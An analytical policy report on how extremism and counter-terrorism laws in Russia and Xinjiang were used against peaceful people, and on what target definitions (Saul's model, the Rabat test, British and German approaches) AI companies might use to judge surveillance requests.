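A July 2025 law removed the requirement that a court ban or dissolve a group before the Justice Ministry could list it as extremist. Now a group goes on the list once a criminal court has convicted somebody of creating, leading or joining it as an "extremist community". The Moscow Times' *Russia Moves to Streamline Process for Labeling Groups as ‘Extremist’* (2025) reports that one member's conviction is enough and that the law also covers unregistered associations. Officials said the change would help them stop dangerous groups sooner. A lawyer, Kaloy Akhilgov, objected that it undermines the principle that each person answers only for their own crimes. A judge is still involved, but the trial is about one defendant, and the other members have no chance to defend the group.

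Lawmakers also made it an offence to search for and access "knowingly extremist" material, punishable by a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles. It covers listed texts and anything else that fits the legal definition. In the first case to reach a court, a student, Sergei Glukhikh, had looked up the Azov regiment and the Russian Volunteer Corps, two armed groups fighting for Ukraine that Russia classes as terrorist. Information about such groups isn't in itself extremist material, so the police rewrote their report to say he had searched for Azov's symbols, one of which is on the list. He received the minimum fine, and an appeal court upheld it. SOVA knew of only three such cases by the spring of 2026, and it considers the offence unconstitutional. A user in Russia who asks an AI model about Azov might commit the same offence.

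### How much of the enforcement is abuse?

SOVA recorded 699 court decisions against 731 people for criminal speech in 2025, up from 500 decisions against 531 people in 2024. It also recorded 289 decisions against 419 people for joining or supporting banned organisations. These totals include convictions under laws on terrorism, the army and wartime history as well as extremism. Speech convictions grew by 38 per cent in SOVA's own records but by 26 per cent in its estimate from official data, so part of the recorded rise reflects better information.

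Most of the cases that SOVA follows involve people who oppose the authorities, but it does not regard them all as wrongful. It sorts them by whether the state had grounds to act. Among the verdicts for calls to extremist activity, it found only one clearly inappropriate, and nearly 40 per cent of the defendants had expressed ethnic hatred. It was much more critical of the non-criminal penalties for inciting hatred, and considered 176 of them, nearly 23 per cent of those it analysed, inappropriate. About 15 per cent of those rulings concerned statements about law enforcement officers, whom a clause on "social" strife can protect as if they were a vulnerable minority.

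Sentencing also varied with the subject. Courts imprisoned 69 per cent of people convicted over pro-Ukrainian statements and about 41 per cent of those convicted over ethnic hatred, though many verdicts covered other charges too. Officials added 341 minors to a separate register of individual "terrorists and extremists" in 2025, up from 161 in 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Adds Record Number of Minors to ‘Terrorist and Extremist’ Register* (2025). The youngest was 14, and officials listed him after he was charged but before any verdict.

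Some prosecutions do address violence. In 2025 courts convicted 42 members of Russian nationalist and neo-Nazi groups, and SOVA considered every one of those decisions appropriate. One group had been preparing an explosion at a Moscow university with many foreign students. The pattern continued in 2026:

- In October a court in the Krasnoyarsk region convicted nine people over attacks and vandalism, according to the state broadcaster, in RT's *В Красноярском крае вынесли приговор организаторам экстремистского сообщества* (2026).
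- In November a 20-year-old from Rubtsovsk, in Siberia, received five years for organising an extremist community. SOVA Center's *В Рубцовске осужден организатор экстремистского* (2026) files the case under action against racism, separately from misuse of the law.
- In December a man in the Arkhangelsk region received six months' forced labour for extremist calls against an ethnic group, as RT's *В Архангельской области суд вынес приговор мужчине за призывы к экстремизму* (2026) reports.

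Assault and bombing would be crimes without the 2002 law. The law adds a way to act against a group while it is still preparing, which is useful when the group is preparing an attack.

The charge alone doesn't show whether a case involves a violent group or a peaceful one. In June 2026 four believers in Surgut received suspended sentences under the articles on extremist organisations and their financing, according to SOVA Center's *В Сургуте вынесен приговор по делу четырех* (2026). In November a man from the Nizhny Novgorod region was sentenced to three and a half years for financing an extremist organisation, according to RT's *Нижегородец получил 3,5 года колонии за финансирование экстремистской организации* (2026). That charge would fit a donor to a neo-Nazi gang or to Navalny's foundation. An AI company that saw only the article number in a customer's request could not tell the two donors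 apart.

### The state's defence

Russia's Supreme Court, in its guidance to judges, presents the criminal provisions as a duty, citing the constitution, human rights treaties and the 2001 Shanghai Convention, under which no motive can justify terrorism, separatism or extremism. In February 2025 Russia's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint that the offence of calling for extremism was too vague, finding no ambiguity that would stop people from foreseeing their liability.

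Before the European Court, the government argued that Witnesses had pressed their views on Orthodox believers, encouraged followers to refuse medical help and taken children preaching without the other parent's consent. It compared them with Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist party whose application the Court had rejected because the party called for the destruction of Israel. The judges found no comparable statements by the Witnesses and no evidence of improper pressure, and noted that Russian law allows an adult to refuse a transfusion. The government's general argument, that societies may act against hatred before it becomes violence, is reasonable, and the Venice Commission largely accepted it. That argument justifies prosecuting the neo-Nazi groups but not banning the Witnesses.

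### Features to look for in other countries' laws

Several features made the abuse possible, and most can be found by reading a statute and a sample of court decisions:

- Some acts count as extremism without violence or incitement to it. The UN's anti-racism committee has urged states to limit their definitions to violence, incitement to it and participation in racist organisations, as the European Court's *Savva Terentyev v. Russia* (2018) records. ODIHR's *Opinion on the Law on Countering Extremist Activity* criticises similarly broad "basic notions" in Moldova's law of 2003, and the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Law no. 100/2025* asks Moldova for a threshold linked to incitement to violence.
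- The law protects officials or undefined "social groups" from hostility, so that criticism of the police can count as hatred.
- A ban on a group automatically makes it a crime to donate to it, and an offence to show its logo.
- Courts can ban texts and groups without hearing the people affected, or can ban a "movement" that has no members to hear.
- Punishment extends to people who only look for information.
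- There is no way off the lists. Russia suspended the Taliban's terrorist status in April 2025, but SOVA notes that it still has no procedure for removing an organisation completely.
- No independent court can overrule the national ones. Moldova, unlike Russia, still answers to the European Court.

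## How did counter-extremism in Xinjiang turn ordinary behaviour into evidence?

Russian prosecutors have to persuade a judge that somebody shared a banned text or kept a banned group going, but police in Xinjiang could send people away for "re-education" without involving a judge. Between 2017 and 2019, officials detained a significant proportion of the region's Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim minorities. The reasons they recorded included wearing a beard, having too many children and applying for a passport.

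The most authoritative account is the assessment by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2022), which drew on Chinese laws, official statistics, court decisions, satellite images and interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom had been in facilities in the region as detainees or staff. It also used leaked government files, but never as the only basis for a finding. Forty interviews, most of them remote, can't measure the size of a system in a region of nearly 26 million people, so the assessment provides much stronger evidence of how the system worked than of how many people it held.

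### From a definition to a list of signs

China's 2015 counterterrorism law defines terrorism as "propositions and actions" that create social panic, endanger public safety, attack people or property, or coerce the state, through methods such as violence, for political, ideological "or other objectives". "Propositions" covers ideas as well as acts, and the law does not define "social panic". Its list of terrorist activities includes disrupting social order, which is far less serious than the killing, serious injury or hostage-taking in the UN benchmark. According to Human Rights Watch, a dozen UN experts concluded in November 2019 that the law flouts international human rights standards.

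Xinjiang's own Regulation on De-extremification, from 2017, first defines extremism as conduct and propositions that use distorted religious teachings or other means to "incite hatred or discrimination and advocate violence". That definition looks much better, and a platform's moderators could use it. But the regulation also prohibits expressions of "extremification", meaning words and deeds that are influenced by extremism, promote radical religious ideas and interfere with "normal production and livelihood". This second definition doesn't require violence. If an AI company asked a contractor for its client's definition, the contractor could truthfully send the sentence about extremism and leave out the one about extremification.

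The regulation lists 15 "primary expressions" of extremification, among them "irregular beards or name selection" and deliberately undermining family planning policies. OHCHR thinks the list may have been an attempt to standardise earlier local ones, the best known of which set out 75 signs of religious extremism. Local authorities and police reportedly began handing it out in December 2014. Its signs include:

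- being a young or middle-aged man with a big beard
- suddenly giving up drinking and smoking, and avoiding people who still do
- resisting "normal" activities such as football and singing competitions
- refusing to watch ordinary films and television
- using satellite receivers or the internet to follow foreign religious programmes
- resisting current policies and regulations

Behavioural indicators are acts or traits that officials treat as signs that a person is or may become an extremist. The government had reasons for the ones it chose. *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (2019), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, describes preachers who tell followers to live without television, ban singing and dancing, and force women to wear long black gowns. Forcing such rules on other people can be abusive. But the list of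 signs covers a man who stops drinking as well as one who threatens his neighbours for drinking.

OHCHR found no evidence that these signs were linked to violence, and said many of them might simply be personal choices in practising Islam. Because militants are rare everywhere, even a sign with some link to violence would mostly flag innocent people. In a hypothetical town of 100,000, suppose that all 20 militants gave up alcohol last year, as did 1,000 other residents who became more devout, fell ill or wanted to save money. Officials who treated giving up alcohol as a sign of extremism would flag every militant, but about 98 per cent of the people they flagged would be innocent.

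Some signs of extremism had no religious content. One was resisting current policies, which is dissent. Another was having more children than the rules allowed. This was already an offence with its own penalty, and the regulation made it possible to treat the parents as extremists too.

### From a sign to a locked centre

The government says it sends serious cases to the criminal courts and "minor" ones to Vocational Education and Training Centres, where people study Chinese, the law and a trade. OHCHR found that the same types of conduct often appear in both categories, and that officials choose between the categories using tests such as whether a person's "subjective malice is not deep".

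The white paper describes three kinds of "trainee", each sent by a different authority. Sending people who had finished a prison sentence but still seemed dangerous required a court order. Prosecutors could waive punishment for people who had posed a real danger but done no harm, if they confessed and accepted training. The police could decide on their own to send people to a centre for acts not serious enough to be a crime, so the people with the weakest case against them had the least protection.

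None of the former detainees whom OHCHR interviewed had a lawyer at any point, felt able to challenge the referral, or knew how long they would stay. Most were held for two to 18 months, under armed guard, and none could go home for a visit. The government has said attendees could leave at any time. About half of the interviewees had occasional supervised visits or calls from relatives, and the rest had no contact with their families.

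The wave of referrals began in April 2017, but the regional rules did not authorise the centres until October 2018. Around then, officials held a kind of trial inside the centres to assign offences to some people they had already detained. They brought the detainees to a "court" in groups, without lawyers, and told them to choose their offences from a list of 72 or 75. One man told OHCHR, "I did not know what I was supposed to confess to".

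A leaked spreadsheet from Karakax county, which OHCHR considers highly likely to be authentic, lists the reasons for detaining 311 people. The reasons include being an "unsafe person", being born in certain years, wearing a veil, and applying for a passport but not leaving the country. Former detainees gave OHCHR similar reasons, such as downloading WhatsApp. Officials told some of them only that there was a quota to fill.

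OHCHR could not confirm how many people were detained. A UN committee noted in 2018 that estimates ranged from tens of thousands to over a million, and the government has said it cannot give a figure because people are always coming and going. Researchers using leaked and official documents have estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of adults from ethnic minorities in some counties were in some form of detention in 2017 and 2018.

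The criminal courts became harsher over the same period. Before 2017, about 11 per cent of people sentenced in Xinjiang received more than five years. In 2017, 87 per cent did, or 86,655 people, more than ten times as many as the year before. The statistics don't separate extremism cases from burglary or murder, but an ordinary crime wave seems unlikely to explain such a jump. In the few judgments that OHCHR could find, courts called acts "extremist" without explaining how they met the legal definition.

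OHCHR concluded that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". The cautious wording reflects that OHCHR is not a court and could not inspect the sites. It also found the allegations of torture and ill-treatment in the centres credible, but could not say how widespread the abuse was. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, says outright that crimes against humanity took place.

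### What the software did

In Xinjiang, a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) gathered data on everyone in the region and flagged people for officials to investigate, so police did not have to wait for a neighbour to report a beard. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used with the system, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. They could not log in or see the central system, so the study shows which tasks officials received through the app but not how the central system ranked people.

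| Data the system drew on | What it flagged |
|---|---|
| Electricity meters | Using an "unusual" amount of power |
| Petrol stations, which check each driver's identity card | Filling up a car registered to somebody else |
| Phone records | A phone that goes "off-grid", or whose user is not its registered owner |
| Checkpoints and cameras | Leaving one's registered area |
| Travel records | Staying abroad "too long" |
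| Searches of phones | Any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, Skype and many virtual private networks |
| Officials' visits to homes | Rarely using the front door, or collecting money for a mosque "with enthusiasm" |

The app singled out 36 types of people for special attention. A few had a plausible connection with violence, such as people who knew how to make explosives or relatives of somebody who had blown themselves up. The list also included unofficial imams and people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission. Relationships also counted, so an official could visit someone because a relative had a new phone number. Human Rights Watch judged that most of the behaviour had no clear relationship to terrorism, and that finding genuine terrorists did not seem to be a central goal.

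The technology was fairly crude. Much of it consisted of rules such as "if the driver is not the car's owner, investigate the driver". The state-owned company behind the system had promised to predict terrorism with big data, but Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central computer did this. Such a system could now use language models to read messages and reports, and OpenAI has reported that some users asked ChatGPT for help with tools to track Uyghurs.

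The app sent every flag to an official as an "investigative mission". The official questioned the person or their relatives, then recorded on a form whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. For high electricity use, the official chose an explanation from a menu that included new appliances, renovation and being a farmer. Anthropic and DeepSeek both require human review for some high-stakes uses, and this arrangement might satisfy them on paper. But the app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and the same campaign detained officials it considered disloyal, so an official who kept clearing people had reason to worry about their own position.

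One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that phones sold in the foreign country where he lived came with it preinstalled. The police asked for a receipt and she sent one. Soon after, they took him to a camp.

### Fifty thousand forbidden files

Police in Xinjiang also searched phones for particular files. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analysed a leaked police list of about 50,000 photos, videos and audio recordings that the authorities called "violent and terrorist". The list identified each file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Police in Urumqi, the regional capital, forced residents to install an app that compared the files on their phones with the list. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones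 and found matches on about 1,400 of them.

Those matches involved about 1,000 different files, which Human Rights Watch classified using their names and the police's own labels. It did not classify the other 49,000 this way, so its percentages don't describe the whole list. It also sorted the phones by what was on them.

| Kind of material | Share of the 1,000 matched files | Share of the 1,400 flagged phones |
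|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent content | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Not identifiable | 28% | 48% |

The columns look contradictory because there were many religious files on few phones and few violent files on many phones. The religious files included readings of every chapter of the Quran, but together they were on only about 170 phones. The violent files, perhaps 90 in all, were on nearly 600. The second column adds up to more than 100 per cent because a phone could hold several kinds of file. Critics of the police will naturally quote the 57 per cent and defenders the 42 per cent, and both figures are correct.

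The 42 per cent figure is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because it covers anything violent or gruesome, and the police list included files showing killings by Mexican drug cartels. Human Rights Watch identified calls for violence on only about 56 of 1.2 million phones, though there may be more among the files it could not identify. The police list also contained a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and two episodes of a Chinese travel show that touched on the war in Syria.

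The phone data doesn't record what happened to the 1,400 owners, but another leaked file suggests what could happen. It lists more than 2,000 people held in Aksu prefecture, about one in ten of them for downloading or sharing such material, or for being related to someone who had. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) presented the list as evidence that technology was selecting people for detention. A former detainee also described a 60-year-old cellmate who had sent his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, which she passed to a friend. He was sentenced to six years in prison and she was sentenced to three.

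### The government's reply

The Chinese government's case begins with deadly attacks. Its white paper lists dozens, including the Urumqi riots of July 2009, in which it says 197 people died, a knife attack at Kunming railway station in March 2014 that killed 31, and a car and bomb attack on an Urumqi market two months later that killed 39. Some of the victims were Muslim clerics. In July 2014 three men killed the 74-year-old imam of Kashgar's main mosque as he walked home from morning prayers. The government says there has been no terrorist incident in Xinjiang since 2016.

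OHCHR accepts that the violence was serious and that Uyghurs have fought with armed groups in Afghanistan and Syria. Human Rights Watch adds that tight state control over information makes accurate accounts hard to get, and that it is unclear how many attacks had links to foreign groups. But neither organisation disputes that Xinjiang had a security problem any government would have had to deal with.

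The white paper's own figures suggest that the response went much wider than the problem. It reports that since 2014 the authorities had arrested 12,995 terrorists and punished 30,645 people for "illegal religious activities". The crackdown may well be part of the reason there have been no attacks since 2016, because locking up a significant part of a population will probably remove some of the dangerous people in it. But that doesn't show that the signs identified the right people. The UN experts warned in 2019 that repressing minorities could make the security risk worse.

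China answered OHCHR's assessment with a 131-page document titled "Fight against terrorism and extremism: Truth and Facts". In it, according to Macau Daily Times' *Human rights*, China accuses "anti-China forces" in the West of using the Uyghurs to destabilise Xinjiang. WorldECR (2022), a trade publication on export controls, quotes China's complaint that the assessment "distorts China's laws and policies". In China Daily's *Accusations of ethnic discrimination, vague definition of terrorism not true*, a spokesman for the regional government says ethnic discrimination "doesn't exist in Xinjiang" and that the rules strictly prohibit it. These general denials don't explain why growing a beard or giving up alcohol should count as a sign of extremism.

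The government also says that the centres have been closed since 2019 and that all the trainees have graduated. OHCHR could not confirm this, and noted that the laws behind the centres remained in force and that long prison sentences seemed to be replacing the centres. Global Issues' *China* (2024) reports that in August 2024, two months after a UN team visited China for talks on counter-terrorism, OHCHR's spokesperson said that "many problematic laws and policies remain in place". The Foreign Ministry responded by calling on the office to respect facts and countries' sovereignty, according to Liu and Zhang's *OHCHR called on to fulfill mandate in a just, objective manner* (2024), in the state-run Global Times.

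### Would a better classifier have helped?

The phone searches in Xinjiang are good evidence that the problem was what the police chose to look for, rather than false positives that better software would reduce. The app matched files by their hashes, which is very accurate because two different files almost never share a hash. When it reported a recording of the Quran, the phone really did contain that recording. The police had put the recording on the list, so a more thorough search would only have found more people who had it.

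Better software would have prevented visits to people flagged because of a wrong meter reading or a clerk's mistake in a phone record. It would not have helped the man with WhatsApp on his phone, because the system was right that he had it.

If the police had limited the list to violent material, the owners of the religious files would have been safe, which would have been a large improvement. But nearly 600 people would still have been liable to interrogation without a lawyer, and perhaps detention without a trial, for having a gruesome video, even if nobody had established its origin and purpose. If the list had stayed the same but every case had gone to court, a judge who applied the same definition of extremism would probably have confirmed most of the flags, since Chinese courts convict in 99.9 per cent of criminal cases.

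Officials treated signs of identity and belief, along with ordinary habits, as evidence of danger, and they could lock people up on that evidence without independent oversight. These two sources of harm made each other worse. An AI company won't learn about either one by asking a contractor about its classifier's error rate or whether a person checks the results.

A company can't rely on spotting religious or ethnic categories in a request. Most of the behaviour that the IJOP flagged had no obvious connection to religion or ethnicity, and the system watched everyone in Xinjiang, including the Han Chinese. The discrimination was largely in what officials did next. Some reports describe checkpoints where officials searched members of minorities while others walked through a "green channel". A request to find households with unusual electricity use doesn't mention faith or ethnicity, so it would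 pass a rule against discriminatory categories. Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent would be more likely to stop it, if someone at the company found out that the meter readings were going to the police.

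## What definition of the target separates the two?

If an AI company asks a customer to define its targets and the customer answers only "extremists", the company has learned very little. Successive UN Special Rapporteurs have warned for two decades that vague definitions are among the most common causes of abuse in counter-terrorism, according to the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies' *Vague definitions of terrorism used to suppress peaceful opposition and undermine rights* (2026).

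The first of them, Martin Scheinin, discussed the problem of defining terrorism in a 2006 UN report. His successor, Emmerson (2016), examined programmes against violent extremism. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, who followed Emmerson, went furthest. She told the UN Human Rights Council in 2020 that "extremism" as a category of crime is in itself incompatible with certain rights, however carefully judges apply it. She warned that, in the name of preventing violent extremism, states had begun to regulate a "pre-terrorist" space, punishing thoughts and acts far removed from any attack without having to prove that anybody intended one. She was also concerned that officials listed peaceful groups as extremist, and cited British counter-terrorism police, who had included the climate movement Extinction Rebellion in a guide to extremist ideologies. The police later withdrew the guide and called the listing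 an error of judgement.

A few months earlier, independent UN experts had raised similar concerns about China in a joint letter on its counterterrorism law and Xinjiang's measures for implementing it (UN Special Procedures, 2019). Ten special rapporteurs and two working groups supported the letter, according to International Campaign for Tibet's *UN experts voice grave concerns about threats to Tibetans and Uyghurs*. The experts listed peaceful assembly, education and freedom of movement among the rights at risk, particularly for Uyghurs and Tibetans. The UN's anti-racism committee had already warned in 2018 that China's "broad definition of terrorism and vague references to extremism" could make peaceful civic and religious expression a crime. China did not accept the criticism. At the session where Ní Aoláin presented her report, China was proposing a resolution on how "deradicalization"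 helps to protect human rights (Human Rights Watch, 2020).

Ní Aoláin's rule is that states should not punish people for peacefully holding or expressing "extreme" views unless those views are "associated with violence or criminal activity". The words "or criminal activity" weaken the rule, because where sharing a religious pamphlet is a crime, every believer who shares one is associated with criminal activity. An AI company that adopts her rule should limit the exception to views associated with violence.

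### A model definition of terrorism

Ben Saul, Ní Aoláin's successor, proposed a narrower model definition in January 2026. Under this definition, an act must meet every requirement to count as terrorism. *Defining Terrorism to Respect and Protect Human Rights* (Tlhacoane, 2026) reproduces the text.

The first requirement is that the offender commit a serious crime that "intentionally causes death, serious bodily injury, or hostage-taking". According to GICJ, Saul left out mental harm, to avoid expanding liability too far, and property damage, except where it is a direct means of killing or injuring people. On this wording, somebody who blows up an empty office at night after phoning in a warning commits a serious crime but not terrorism. Many people will find that too narrow, because warnings don't always get through and such bombs do frighten a city. But the same wording prevents protesters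 who only damage property from being classed as terrorists.

The offender must also aim either to spread terror among the public or a particular group, or to "unduly compel" a government or international organisation. The word "unduly", which the older UN benchmark lacked, leaves room for fair pressure, since strikes and marches are also attempts to compel governments. A security ministry would probably call most pressure undue, but under Saul's definition that matters only once somebody has been killed, seriously hurt or taken hostage.

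Unlike Saul's definition, European law includes the purpose of "seriously destabilising" or destroying a country's fundamental political, constitutional, economic or social structures. The Council of Europe has included this purpose in a draft protocol, which according to its parliamentary assembly, PACE, would create the first binding and comprehensive international definition of terrorism. PACE welcomed a common definition but noted concerns about this wording. It had observed that some EU states stretch their terrorism laws to cover non-violent movements, public protests and non-governmental organisations. A general strike, for example, may well destabilise an economy, and its organisers may intend it to.

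Saul next requires that the offender intend to advance a "political or ideological purpose, which must be a substantial purpose". This excludes kidnapping for ransom and most cartel violence, and Saul told the Human Rights Council that states should keep organised crime out of their definitions. He also left out religious motives because he thinks including them stigmatises believers more than it helps prosecutors. Prosecutors would lose little, because a court could usually treat a killer's religious programme as ideological.

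However, if a definition requires an ideological motive, proving it means that police have to find out what a suspect reads and believes. A Canadian trial judge struck down a similar requirement in 2006, fearing that it would discourage religious and political expression, but Canada's Supreme Court upheld it in 2012. Under Saul's definition, ideology matters only when somebody has also committed serious violence, which protects people who hold the ideology but aren't violent. A system that searches for ideology alone removes that protection.

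Finally, the act must intentionally cause "serious damage to a country or an international organization". Saul's text sets no threshold for serious damage. A court could decide that a single street stabbing isn't serious enough, even if the attacker had a manifesto.

### What the model leaves out on purpose

Saul also lists conduct that is never terrorism. One exclusion covers advocacy, protest, dissent and industrial action that does not intentionally cause death or serious injury. It mostly repeats the harm requirement, but it would settle some cases. For example, French workers have locked managers in their offices during disputes. A hostile prosecutor could call that hostage-taking, but under the exclusion it could not be terrorism.

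Another of Saul's exclusions covers the work of impartial humanitarian organisations under the laws of war. An aid agency may have to negotiate with an armed group to get a convoy through, and a classifier trained to find contact with that group would flag the agency's messages. Saul also excludes fighting that complies with the laws of war, and the official activities of state armed forces so far as they comply with international law.

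His last exclusion is much riskier. It covers acts meant to create or restore democracy, the rule of law or constitutional government, or to protect human rights. Unlike the exclusion for protest, it has no limit on harm, so read literally it would excuse bombing a market if the bomber sincerely wanted elections. States have their own reasons for wanting such exclusions. Algeria's representative reminded the Council that others had once labelled his country's liberation movement terrorist, and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation asked for an exclusion for people resisting occupation. An AI company could copy the exclusions for protest and aid and leave this one out.

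The model definition is advisory, and agreement among states looks unlikely. Saul (2026) explains in *A House Divided* that the UN's regular review of its counter-terrorism strategy went to a vote in July 2026 for the first time in 20 years, and that states managed only to renew the 2023 text.

### When speech counts as incitement

Saul's definition deals with acts, but a content classifier reads speech, and most violent propaganda never directly causes an attack. The usual UN test for speech comes from the Rabat Plan of Action, which experts drew up in 2012 after workshops organised by the UN human rights office. It concerns advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Courts should weigh six factors:

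- context, meaning the social and political situation at the time
- the speaker's standing and influence over the audience
- intent, for which carelessness or recklessness is not enough
- content and form, including how direct the call is
- extent, meaning how public the speech was and how many people it reached
- likelihood of harm, including how soon it might follow

Ní Aoláin applied the same approach to terrorism. She wanted courts to require a "reasonable probability" that the words would succeed in inciting a terrorist act.

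A classifier that sees only the text of a post can judge its content and form, and perhaps guess at intent, but it cannot assess the other four factors. "Burn them out tonight" could be a line from a play, a joke between friends, or an order from a militia leader to thousands of followers during a riot. A high score is therefore a reason to look further, not proof of incitement. A platform can reasonably delete posts that fall well short of the Rabat threshold, which the experts designed for criminal punishment, because a deletion is much easier to undo than a prison sentence.

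The Rabat test also extends beyond violence to incitement to discrimination. That is defensible, but it makes the test easier for an abusive state to misuse. Ní Aoláin noted that states have used hate speech laws against the minorities those laws were supposed to protect, and even against people complaining about discrimination.

The Venice Commission, in its opinion on Moldova's Law no. 100 of 2025, advised requiring intent and setting a high threshold linked to incitement to violence. Requiring intent protects a journalist who republishes a militant's speech to report on it. The threshold also protects somebody who means every offensive word but calls for no attack. The Commission asked for both conditions even though Moldova had reason to worry about its security, since its authorities accused Russia of trying to sway that year's parliamentary election.

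### The case for covering non-violent extremism

Several democracies think a definition limited to violence would make them act too late. In March 2024 the British government defined extremism as promoting or advancing "an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance" that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn or undermine the country's system of parliamentary democracy, or to intentionally create a "permissive environment" in which others can do either. The definition creates no crime. Ministers and officials use it to decide which groups to meet or fund.

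Germany goes further because Hitler became chancellor legally and then dismantled the republic. Its post-war constitution lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", and its domestic intelligence service monitors movements that work towards that end, whether or not they use violence. A definition based only on violence would miss a party that planned to win power legally and then abolish elections.

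Some researchers add that non-violent groups prepare people for violence. Alex Schmid, whose definition of extremism was one of those tested on Gemma 4, argued in a 2014 paper for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism that many extremists refrain from violence only because it doesn't suit them yet, unlike people such as Gandhi, who reject it on principle. The British network al-Muhajiroun fits his argument. Its best-known leader, Anjem Choudary, stayed out of prison for years by choosing his words carefully. Men who had moved in its circles murdered a soldier in London in 2013 and led the London Bridge attack in 2017. Courts jailed Choudary in 2016 for inviting support for Islamic State and gave him a life sentence in 2024 for directing a terrorist organisation.

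But the attackers' histories show only that some violent men had passed through the network, not how many of its followers became violent. To know whether membership predicts violence, a researcher would also have to study the people who attended a few meetings, handed out leaflets and went home, and they rarely appear in case files. Xinjiang's lists of behavioural signs had the same problem, because a trait common among militants was also common among harmless people.

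Ní Aoláin pointed to a UN Development Programme study of extremism in Africa. Of the recruits interviewed, 51 per cent gave religious reasons for joining a violent group, but 57 per cent admitted to limited or no understanding of religious texts, and 71 per cent said that "government action" finally pushed them to join. These are self-reports, and a former fighter may find it easier to blame the army than himself. The figures don't rule out ideology as a cause, since half the recruits named religion, but they do suggest that repression is also a cause, so detaining preachers to prevent attacks could lead to more violence. She also described the evidence linking extremist content online to violence offline as limited and contested, and said that whether radicalisation predicts terrorism is still debated.

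Germany also limits its action against non-violent extremism. In 2017 the Constitutional Court found that the far-right National Democratic Party wanted to abolish the democratic order, but refused to ban it because it had no realistic prospect of succeeding. The court also limited the protected order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, so criticism of a government or policy doesn't count as an attack on it. Britain has no equivalent court procedure for its definition of extremism. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, objected that the definition concentrated on ideas rather than actions and offered no appeal to an independent body.

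The two sides disagree less about ideology than about what a state may do to people who hold one. A ministry can refuse to fund a group that despises democracy even if the group has not hurt anyone, and scholars have good reason to study peaceful extremists. A system that picks out individuals for the police needs a stricter standard, because the evidence that peaceful views lead to violence is too weak to justify arresting people for them. An AI company can let a researcher use the British definition to sort manifestos and refuse to let a police contractor use it to produce a ranked list of names.

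### Three questions about a target

The UN model, the Rabat test and the advice to Moldova suggest three questions to ask about a target definition:

1. Does it name conduct, or a belief or identity? "People who raise money for attacks" names conduct. "Radical Muslims" names a belief, however the customer goes on to qualify it.
2. Does it require violence or incitement to it? Words such as "destabilising", "harmful" and "destructive" don't do so, because officials can apply them to almost anything.
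3. Does it exclude protest, dissent and ordinary association? Some states treat unregistered groups as suspect, but the UN Human Rights Committee stated in November 2026 that people need no state permission to form or join an association, according to Makiwa (2026), in *Freedom of Association Does Not Require State Authorisation*.

The table applies them to three official definitions that a customer might paste into a request.

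| Definition | Conduct or belief? | Violence or incitement required? | Protest excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's counterterrorism law (2015), on terrorism | Both: "propositions and actions" | No, violence is one example of a method | No |
| British government (2024), on extremism | Promoting a belief | No, hatred or intolerance is enough | Only in the accompanying guidance |
| Xinjiang's Regulation on De-extremification (2017), on extremism | Both: conduct and propositions | Yes, advocating violence | No |

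China's national definition fails on all three questions. Its list of methods begins with violence, but the words "such as" allow others, and the aim may be political, ideological or "other". The definition could therefore cover a strike leader who alarmed the authorities.

The British definition fails the question about violence. It does better on conduct than it first seems, because a person has to promote an ideology, and the guidance says that simply holding a belief is not extremism. The guidance also protects lawful protest. A customer who pasted in the definition without the guidance would leave out most of these protections, so a company should ask for both.

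The Xinjiang sentence is better than the British one on violence, but officials in Xinjiang detained people over beards and passport applications under the regulation that contained it. Much of the harm came from the regulation's broader clause on "extremification". British officials have mostly used their sentence to decide whom to invite to meetings. A company that judged the two governments by these sentences alone would therefore trust the wrong one.

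A poor definition is therefore much stronger evidence than a good one. A customer who says that the target is "religious extremists and people who undermine stability" has told the company what the system is for. Sending Saul's definition shows only that the customer can find it online, because a persecutor who knows what the company wants to hear will send it too.

### How a good definition fails in practice

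States can agree with a definition and still act as they choose. When Saul presented his model definition to the Human Rights Council in March 2026, Cuba's representative agreed that imprecise definitions endanger human rights. Iran's representative used the elements of Saul's definition to accuse the country's enemies of terrorism over a bombed school, and Ukraine's did the same over Russian attacks on civilians. Several non-governmental organisations told the Council that refining the definition was not enough and states should dismantle the counter-terrorism powers built up since 2001. They argued that such powers are designed to get around fair trials. That is too sweeping for a law like Germany's, but they are right that a definition has no effect unless somebody enforces it.

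A narrow definition of terrorism can also coexist with broad offences built around it. In Britain it is a crime to express support for a banned organisation, so a person can commit a terrorism offence by holding a placard. In a 2024 letter to the British government, UN experts raised concern about an alleged pattern of misusing terrorism law against journalists and activists, some of whom faced charges under that provision. Britain banned the protest group Palestine Action in July 2025, and about 3,000 people have been arrested for supporting it, according to Amnesty in Salisbury &amp; South Wiltshire's *UN criticises ‘vague’ terrorism laws* (2026). Saul objected to the ban at a March 2026 press conference, noting that British courts had called it disproportionate (OHCHR, *Press Conference*). The case was before the Supreme Court in November. Whatever the judges decide, a classifier built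 to find "support for terrorism" under that law would mostly find people with placards, even if terrorism itself were defined as Saul defines it.

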